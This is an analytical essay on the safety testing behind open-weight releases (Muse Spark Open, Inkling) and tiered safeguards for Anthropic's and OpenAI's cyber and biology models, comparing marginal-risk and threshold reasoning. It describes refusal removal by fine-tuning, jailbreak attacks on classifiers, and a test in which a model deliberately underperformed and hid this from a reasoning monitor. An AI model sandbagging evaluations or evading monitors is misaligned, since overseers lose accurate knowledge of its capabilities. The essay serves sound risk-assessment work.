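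Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives only a short account of the safety work. Meta evaluated the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and found that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta also reports strong safeguards across the risks it measured. The post links to a model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon".

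In the post, Meta doesn't say whether it used adversarial fine-tuning or whether the model was still high risk without safeguards. Those details belong in a model card or full report, so leaving them out of a brief announcement isn't evidence that Meta skipped the tests. But readers can't tell from the announcement alone how Meta got from its earlier findings to an open release.

In July, Meta defined high risk by what a model can do before safeguards are added, and it put Muse Spark 1.1 in that category for chemistry and biology. People who remove the refusals from Muse Spark Open should be able to use the same dangerous ability, unless Meta reduced it in later versions.

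Meta may have reduced the ability by filtering more data or by using further training to remove some of the model's knowledge. If so, a low score on the released model would not be enough, and the most useful results would come from a version that testers had fine-tuned and given relevant documents.

Another possibility is that the model still has the ability and Meta is relying on refusals trained into the weights. The extra safety training fits this explanation best. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta added it because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own. Better refusals would help against casual misuse, especially by people who use the model as published. They would do much less against someone who alters the weights, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, or downloads a copy that someone else has altered.

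Meta may also have accepted the remaining risk because similar models were already public. The April comparison with open model A would support this argument, at least in biology, but it used scores from an earlier Muse Spark. A developer that relies on this argument should repeat the comparison with the model it is about to release, after giving both models the same fine-tuning.

The full report could distinguish between these explanations by including results from the April tests of practical steps towards an attack, run on the released model, a version with its refusals suppressed, and a version trained further in the dangerous subjects. It should also assess whether the model helps develop new biological weapons, which Meta said in April it would leave for a future deployment. Open weights make that assessment more important because groups with money and expertise can now retrain the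 model without Meta knowing.

Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video as well as text, according to عرب 48, so OpenAI's reassurance that gpt-oss can't process images doesn't apply to it. It is also about seven times as large as the bigger gpt-oss model, which makes retraining more expensive. It is easier to run than its size suggests, because Meta adapted it to run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta also points developers to software for further training. Two desktops are unlikely to be enough for a serious attempt to retrain all 816 billion parameters, but they could run a copy that someone else had retrained.

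People can also use Muse Spark Open through hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. These companies can add filters and ban users, so their users may face more restrictions than someone with a downloaded copy. Meta's safety decision still has to account for the downloaded copy, because users who run into a restriction can switch to it.

The model does not seem to be the strongest open model in every respect. Meta claims it is the most capable one from the United States, and on one coding test in Meta's own results it scored 76.4, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85. This weakens the case that the release gives attackers new software capabilities, but it matters little for chemistry and biology, where Meta had found the greater danger.

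The outside tests of the April model can't settle these questions, since they covered an earlier version without fine-tuning. Any outside group with enough computing power can now remove the refusals, train the model further and check Meta's conclusions without Meta's permission, which was impossible while Muse Spark was closed.

### Meta's case for opening and the objections

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's broader reasons in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on the day Glimmer came out. He argues that concentrating very capable AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous, and proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He finds it implausible that people would be safest if they had to trust a small group to use such systems for everyone's benefit.

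Zuckerberg also thinks wider access can improve security because more people can find and fix weaknesses. The Greek site InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) reports that he wants developers to give the government intermediate versions of models during training, along with technical staff to help protect critical infrastructure. For chemical and biological threats, he would focus more on controlling the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, and on developing treatments faster.

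This is a serious argument in cybersecurity. The investigators at Hugging Face needed open models when closed ones blocked their work, and defenders can often repair a flaw once they know about it. But this advantage depends on defenders acting first, and many organisations are slow to update their software. Giving defenders early access, as Zuckerberg proposes doing with the government, would help whether or not the weights later became public.

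The argument is less convincing in biology. Physical controls are important because instructions alone can't produce a weapon, but one of Meta's tests measures whether a model can get around one such control, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Meta reports that the score rose from 54.1 for the original Muse Spark to 63.2 for version 1.1. This suggests that developers can't treat physical controls as wholly separate from what their models can do, though a test score doesn't prove that an attacker would succeed with a real supplier. Treatments also take longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

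Zuckerberg's case for wide access neither shows nor requires that a particular model is below a capability threshold. Someone could accept that Muse Spark Open is dangerously capable and still think the benefits of releasing it outweigh the harms. That position is defensible, but it has to be supported by comparing benefits and harms, not by testing how often the released model refuses.

Meta also has commercial reasons to favour openness. AFP notes in Khaleej Times that looser American regulation of open models would strengthen Meta against OpenAI, Anthropic and its Chinese rivals. Its closed competitors have the opposite interest. These incentives don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to want test results that outsiders can check.

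In April, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, spoke of "plans to open-source future versions" of Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By October, Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie.

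Holding back its best model gives Meta time to learn how people use it before publishing a weaker one, and may also give others time to strengthen their defences. But unlike a capability threshold, a policy of opening models once they are no longer the best sets no fixed limit on how capable an opened model can be. Muse Spark remained just as capable in chemistry after Muse Wonder appeared. A stronger closed model doesn't make the older one safe to publish unless defences have improved enough to offset that ability.

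In April, Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk were mainly responsible for the risk ratings. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would decide whether new models meet safety criteria the board has approved, according to reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. The change could make it harder for executives under competitive pressure to approve a release on their own.

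## Inkling and the comparison with models already public

A developer can defend publishing a model's weights by arguing that people can already download equally capable models, so one more makes little difference. It can do so without claiming that the model is below a danger threshold. OpenAI used this argument alongside its threshold finding when it released gpt-oss. Thinking Machines made it the main justification for publishing Inkling, its first open-weight model, in July 2026.

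### Marginal risk and absolute thresholds

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A marginal risk in this sense can be large. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out an influential method for assessing it. The word "marginal" confused some readers, and a co-author later explained on AI Snake Oil that it refers to a comparison with closed models and with other technology, such as the internet.

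Under this method, an assessor starts with a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The assessor then works out how much of the risk exists without open models and how well society already defends against it, and only then judges what open models add. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer.

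Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They found that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. The risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done harm this way.

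The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Thinking Machines notes Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. A developer that wants to publish a strong model today has to redo the cyber comparison.

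The US government took a similar approach later in 2024. *Background*, a chapter of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater from open models than from closed ones, and greater from large AI models than from smaller models or other technology. It must also come from future releases, beyond what people can already do with published weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concludes that the government should not restrict open weights. But the agency also warns that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

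That warning reflects the difference between a marginal finding and a below-threshold result. Let B be the best score anyone can get from the open models already public, N the best score from the new model once people have its weights, and T the capability threshold. The new model is below the threshold if:

N < T

It adds no capability to what is already public if:

N ≤ B

Either statement can be true without the other. Suppose the threshold is 45 solved tasks, as in the earlier example. If the best public model solves 50 and the new one solves 48, the new one is over the threshold but adds nothing by this measure. If the best public model solves 20 and the new one solves 40, the new one is below the threshold but solves twice as many tasks as any model people could already download.

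The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the first kind, measuring help beyond the tools of 2021. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with current open-weight models, which is a much easier standard to meet when those models are strong.

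### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines published it on 15 July under a licence that permits almost any use. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the company announced a smaller version, Inkling-Small, at the same time but held back the weights until it had finished testing them. It released those weights on 30 July.

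Thinking Machines' own tests of dangerous capability covered offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured what the models knew and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. A broader set of tests covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour when the models had tools. Because Inkling can process images and sound, the company also tested harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all of these tests.

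Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons-related science. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests. Scale AI searched for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.

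Thinking Machines combines two findings in its one-sentence summary of the outside results. Testers did not identify capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The capability finding is much more important for an open release. FAR.AI presumably reached this one, because its task was to elicit capabilities.

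Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to suppress refusals and ran its dangerous-capability tests on them. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss not to refuse, but it trained the model further in dangerous subjects as well. Thinking Machines describes no such further training.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for these tests before or after fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether "comparable" means slightly ahead of the other open models or well behind them. Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

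The card's safety scores measure refusals in the released models. FORTRESS has one set of adversarial prompts and another of harmless ones, and StrongREJECT also tests responses to harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models. The scores for Inkling-Small come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
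|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

Inkling had the best adversarial score of the open models in this table, and it rarely refused harmless requests. The models score almost the same on StrongREJECT. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Inkling there but gets less than half Inkling's score on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. Conclusions about refusals therefore depend heavily on the choice of test, and none of these scores measures what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

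The company calls showing that a model does not advance the dangerous-capability frontier "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. It concluded that they would not, because people could already download models of similar or greater strength.

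Thinking Machines hasn't said what result would have stopped the release, so for now outsiders can judge Inkling only by comparing it with other models. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions, and expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Whether the comparison was fair

A comparison between models is fair only if testers try equally hard with each one. If they remove the new model's refusals but leave the other models' refusals in place, they exaggerate what the release adds, which makes the developer too cautious. OpenAI partly made this mistake when it compared gpt-oss with rival models.

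A more dangerous mistake can occur when two models start out equal but respond differently to training. Suppose both solve 30 tasks with their refusals removed. After the same training in a dangerous subject, one solves 34 and the other 44. If the weaker model is already public, publishing the stronger one lets attackers solve 10 more tasks, even though the original scores were the same.

This possibility matters for Inkling because its developer presents it as a good base for customisation and sells a service for fine-tuning it. Testing a model after training it to comply reveals little about how well it learns new skills. A better test would be to give Inkling and the strongest competing open models the same additional training in biology and cybersecurity and compare the results.

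Such a test is feasible because anyone with enough computing power can download an open model, remove its refusals and train it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on company safety frameworks, warns that developers find it very difficult to evaluate a competitor's model accurately. That is a serious problem when the competitor's model is closed.

The general scores in the model card give some idea of how much room for error Thinking Machines had.

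| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks at a computer's command line | 63.8% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 64% |
| SWE-bench Pro, software engineering | 54.3% | 62.1% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 87.2% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 88.8% |

GLM-5.2 leads Inkling by almost 19 points on command-line work, which is close to what an attacker needs. Users could improve GLM-5.2 too, so fine-tuning would have to help Inkling much more than GLM-5.2 for Inkling to become the better hacking tool. The marginal argument therefore looks fairly strong in cybersecurity, although these are not hacking tests.

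The four models score within four points of each other in science, so a small difference in how they respond to biology training could change their order. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had the same pattern. Unpublished results from FAR.AI or the company's own biology tests might show a clearer gap.

### Ease of use

Two models with the same score can differ in how many people are able to use them. The full version of Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which takes 16 Nvidia H200 processors. A compressed version runs on eight.

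Inkling-Small's size gives it much less protection, because a compressed copy can run on two H200 processors. Yet the model does slightly better than the larger Inkling on several tests, scoring 89.5% on GPQA Diamond and 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, another software engineering test. Publishing it therefore gave people who could not run Inkling access to much of the same ability. Comparing only the two models' highest scores would miss this wider access.

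But a comparison with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a rival to Inkling-Small, supports the company's position. The two models are almost the same size, with 284 billion parameters for V4 Flash and 276 billion for Inkling-Small, and both score 40 on a general capability index. V4 Flash scored only 32.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, against 71.6% for Inkling-Small. Someone looking for a small, capable model that would help with a dangerous request could therefore have found an easier option before Inkling-Small came out.

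Inkling-Small also recalls fewer facts than Inkling or V4 Flash. It answered 20.6% of the questions on the factual test SimpleQA Verified, compared with 43.9% for Inkling and 34.1% for V4 Flash. It may therefore know less about biology, although a user can fill the gaps by supplying documents or connecting a search engine.

Inkling accepts images, so Thinking Machines can't offer the reassurance about laboratory work that OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. But other open models also accept images. Kimi K2.6 outscored Inkling on both image tests in the model card, and the smaller MiMo V2.5 has scores for both images and audio. Inkling-Small beat MiMo V2.5 on all three audio tests, with the widest gap on one where it scored 54.9% against 30.4%. Audio seems less important than images for the kinds of misuse that capability thresholds cover, though it could matter for fraud.

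Capability scores also leave out differences in the number of users. GovAI points out that some accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, probably grow with the number of people using a model. A popular new release could increase these harms even if it is no more capable than competing models. The effect on deliberate misuse is less clear, since a determined attacker needs only one suitable model.

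### When small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the threshold is again 45 tasks, the best open model solves 30, and developers consider a release acceptable if it solves at most two more tasks than the best model already public. The first release solves 32, the second 34, and the eighth 46, so a model over the threshold becomes public even though every developer followed the rule.

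Nobody can withdraw published weights, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparisons with earlier open releases as a basis for publishing weights, calling the practice a "slippery slope". The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, similarly says that developers or regulators must establish a stable level of tolerable risk before assessing marginal risk.

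Open models also help developers build new ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A release that adds nothing to what attackers can do today may still make the next model cheaper or better, and comparing current scores does not measure that effect.

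Having many developers may make the problem worse. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month, for a total of 10%. That total is right if the companies build on each other's releases or if each model creates a separate danger. If all ten publish similar models that are 1% better than the same predecessor, attackers gain much less. The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a developer can pass a marginal test by making the same progress in smaller steps, and the test doesn't limit how quickly those steps follow each other.

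Models can also differ little from one another when all of them score high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's biology comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals, the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In that situation, a finding that one more model adds little is accurate, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the whole group has become.

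Hosted models face similar pressure. According to GovAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If one company releases a capable model with weak protections, several others might relax theirs at the same time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this could go further if companies also counted the systems they expect from competitors. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

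Defenders of marginal risk can reply, with good reason, about any single release that if attackers can already download a better model, keeping Inkling private would not stop them, and everyone else would lose its benefits. NTIA values the comparison because it keeps governments from restricting open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The reply is strongest when a new model is clearly weaker than the public ones, as Inkling probably is in cybersecurity. It is weaker when the new model matches or slightly exceeds them, because the release is then one of the small steps.

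They can also reply that a given capability may become less dangerous over time. The *International AI Safety Report* says that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low while models improve. Publishing a model does less harm once companies have repaired the flaws it can find. Thinking Machines makes a version of this argument when it says that defenders are already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. But the company offers no measurement of how well defenders are doing, and they may be dealing with attacks without stopping them.

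A fixed baseline would keep most of what is useful about the comparison. In the example with eight releases, developers could agree to measure every new model against the original score of 30 and allow a total increase of 5. The second release, at 34, would pass, but the third would fail at 36. Developers could raise the limit later if they had evidence that defences had improved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that developers should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

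Tse and colleagues propose something similar. They set fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. They then estimate a model's danger from its capability, how people will use it, who might attack and how resilient society is. Better defences can change this estimate, but the red lines stay the same when another company releases a model.

If public models are already over the threshold, a developer can still argue for releasing another one, but it should present the decision as a judgement about added harm and benefit, not as a finding that the model is safe. The method of Kapoor and colleagues supplies only part of that judgement. They say it provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and does not cover unanticipated dangers.

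### What other developers have published

A marginal comparison is easier to check when the developers of the older models have published good tests, but few have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what AI companies reported about their tests. It lists some companies that tested models with refusals suppressed but did not mention fine-tuning them in the dangerous subject, and others that reported no tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models without evaluations comparable to those done for a similarly capable model released a few weeks earlier.

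DeepSeek has published safety results for its R1 model with and without its risk-control system, which screens conversations in the hosted service. People who download the weights don't get that system, so the results without it are closer to what they will see. But the model still had its trained refusals, so the results don't show what it could do without them.

| Release | Tests with safeguards removed | Further training in dangerous subjects | Overall |
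|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Yes, on variants fine-tuned to comply | None described | Safeguards removed only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outer layer only | None known to Casper and colleagues | Neither in full |
| Muse Spark Open | Launch post doesn't say | Launch post doesn't say | Unclear from the launch post |

OpenAI's tests remain the most complete of these, and only DeepSeek's model is older. Inkling's tests show that a smaller company can at least test a model with its refusals removed before publishing it, even a model with 975 billion parameters. Publishing the scores would take little more work.

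Because the main open models are public, a government institute or an independent laboratory could remove their refusals, give them all the same further training and keep a common list of scores. A developer that claims its model adds little could then run the same tests on it and show how far it falls short of the others, without waiting for competitors to disclose better results.

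## Hosted fine-tuning and relaxed safeguards for approved users

A developer can widen access considerably without releasing a model's weights. It can let customers fine-tune the model on its servers or relax some safeguards for vetted users, and it can reverse either change. Anthropic launched two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, then suspended access to them and later restored it. Even when a developer can reverse a change, it still has to determine whether its earlier tests cover the new users.

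### Control over hosted fine-tuning

Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, lets customers supply the data, write their own training loop and choose the loss function, the formula that determines which answers training favours.

Because the provider keeps the weights, it can check the training data, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, monitor what the customer does with it, and withdraw it. Research since 2024 has shown that customers can get past such checks. Checking the data reveals less when the customer also decides how training uses the data. As a more direct check, a provider could run a short private test of dangerous ability on the tuned model after each job and compare the score with the original model's, although a short test can miss an ability that appears only under unusual prompts.

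The provider's published test results also no longer cover the models its customers use. The provider tested one set of weights, and each customer now uses a different set, possibly with weaker refusals.

Safeguards outside the model should hold up better, because customers can't remove them through fine-tuning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags suspicious traffic, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic built this system for its own model, but a fine-tuning provider could use the same design. The provider would have to recheck the probe on each tuned model, since training can change the activity the probe reads. The separate model would probably need less adjustment.

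Providers can also limit fine-tuning to vetted defenders, as Thinking Machines proposes. Fine-tuning can help them in their work. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

Before opening a fine-tuning service, a developer needs to know what customers could train the model to do. People who hold the weights can do everything that hosted customers can, so a low score after serious adversarial fine-tuning applies to both groups. Thinking Machines had part of this evidence for Inkling. It tested the model without refusals, which covers a Tinker customer who removes the refusals but not one who trains the model in a dangerous subject.

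Inkling's weights are public, so refusing someone a Tinker account would not stop them from training the model elsewhere. Tinker mainly matters for people who lack the hardware to train it themselves. With a closed model, the developer's own service may be the only way for outsiders to train it, in which case the developer can't argue that they could train it anyway.

OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss would support offering hosted fine-tuning of that model, provided attackers are no more capable than OpenAI assumed. It wouldn't support offering hosted fine-tuning of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that more fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that testers didn't see, so OpenAI would need new tests before letting customers fine-tune Astra.

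### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of partners. Its first users came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

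Anthropic also planned to lift a different set of safeguards for biology researchers, so one model would have three groups of users under different restrictions.

| Users | Safeguards lifted | Most relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| General public | None | Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards |
| Cybersecurity partners | Cybersecurity | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Approved biology researchers | Biology and chemistry, but not cybersecurity | Refusal-suppressed version and Mythos 5 |

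Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off for its cyber capability results. It gives no separate scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers trigger so consistently on these tests that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The difference between the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores therefore shows roughly how much cyber capability a partner gains when Anthropic lifts the safeguards.

| Cyber test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
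|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, complete working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, stages of an exploit completed | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz, ability to write to a program's memory or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Anthropic ran the Firefox test on Mythos 5, the model its partners get, so the 88% success rate bears directly on whether to give them access. Testing only Fable 5 would have measured Fable 5's classifiers and Opus 4.8. The score would have been around 9%, which would have been useless for that decision.

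The size of the gap also depends on the test. On CyberGym it is less than six points, so a developer looking only at this result might think the safeguard blocks very little. Both models can find known flaws, but Mythos 5 is far better at turning a flaw into a working attack.

After a test without safeguards, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, because the upper tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The scores still worried Anthropic enough to add protections for the public. Anthropic's decision to relax them for partners depends on whether it can trust those partners with a strong hacking tool and whether they can keep others from using it.

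Fable 5's safety depends on its classifiers. On ExploitBench they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, but nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic also arranged deliberate attacks. The UK AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single harmful cyber questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but by release it couldn't reliably complete long attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to finish 5% of mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

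A public bug bounty, which paid people for successful attacks, drew about 100,000 attempts. None produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Despite the number of attempts, this is limited evidence about Fable 5, because participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and had less access than Fable 5's customers. Participants had no API access and couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, while Fable 5's customers can use the API and automate their attempts.

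All of this evidence concerns the public product. Even if the classifiers had stopped every attack, that would not help Anthropic decide whether to lift them for a partner, because the partner would use the model without them.

For biology, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 with refusals suppressed in expert red-teaming, trials with human teams and the automated tests on known weapons. It used the final version in the automated tests on novel weapons and an exercise in plant biology, where it did not expect refusals to reduce the model's performance. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

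It treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also concludes that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones, though it considers this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against the second conclusion came from the plant exercise, in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned a response to an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. This suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for some missing expertise, though six teams are too few for a firm conclusion.

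Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers, so the conclusion about novel weapons also holds for approved biology researchers, though only by a narrow margin. For known weapons, Anthropic had already found the model capable enough to require safeguards. When it lifts the biology safeguards for a researcher, its checks on that person have to make up for the missing classifiers.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. This model is more capable than the previous version, so a low score from June can't justify giving partners the same relaxed safeguards.

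### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI sometimes gives approved users a different model as well as fewer restrictions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed three levels of access. Ordinary users had standard safeguards, verified defenders had more precise ones, and people running authorised test attacks could use a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI recommends the Daybreak Blue tier for most defenders, which offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adapted to security work. Daybreak Red offers specially trained models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

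OpenAI compared how often each option completed requests for advanced tasks such as building exploit chains. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports rates of 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for Daybreak Blue, so Blue access made almost no difference on these tasks. It may help more with everyday work such as malware analysis and incident response. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports that Blue removes safeguards that interfere with this work.

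The jump to 95% probably reflects greater skill as well as fewer refusals, because OpenAI changed the weights. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol with its refusals suppressed would help separate the two effects, but it couldn't replace a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has had additional training. Fine-tuning by a customer raises the same problem.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, with different restrictions for different users. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the public version helps with code review and patching but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack on a flaw works. A small group of alpha testers got full access to the model's cyber abilities, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the alpha testers include the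 US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra are for Daybreak Blue access, and the company notes that they don't reflect the default product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it also built a set of 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. These results describe what Blue users could do. They are also a minimum for what the alpha testers could do, assuming that full access allows everything Blue access does.

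However, a tier can keep its name while what it permits changes. In August, only 2% of advanced requests were completed under Blue access. Astra's perfect exploit score in the same tier is hard to reconcile with that result unless the two tests differ a lot or OpenAI loosened the restrictions.

What the public can do with Astra depends on its refusals and the classifiers around it. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the attacks on Fable 5, these results are evidence only about the public version.

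Astra's biology results show how much uncertainty refusals can create. Astra scored 63.33% on the 60-question Tacit Knowledge test that OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that the score rises to 90.00% if refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons count as correct. The company's indicative threshold is 80%. These scores correspond to about 38 correct answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Astra would reach the threshold if it could answer 10 of those 16 questions correctly.

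OpenAI sensibly relied on the higher score, which counts refusals as correct answers, and treated Astra as High in biology. But this adjustment works only when a model refuses fairly few questions. If a model refused all 60, it would score 100% and the testers would learn nothing about its biology capability. Testing a version with refusals suppressed would avoid this problem, and the result would also apply to users for whom OpenAI might later relax its biology safeguards.

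Testing a model without safeguards can still underestimate its capabilities if it deliberately underperforms. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous subjects fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to do this. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The model was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it holds back on its own, but it does mean testers should compare the score with other evidence, such as what approved users manage to do.

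### What replaces a lifted safeguard

When a developer lifts a filter for some users, it has to rely more on vetting those users and controlling what they do. In TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations as controls. It also considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic keeps all Mythos 5 and Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

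A capability test can't show whether these controls work. The developer has to test them separately, and some useful tests would be fairly simple.

| Control | Problem it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Impostors apply for access | Testers submit false applications and few get through |
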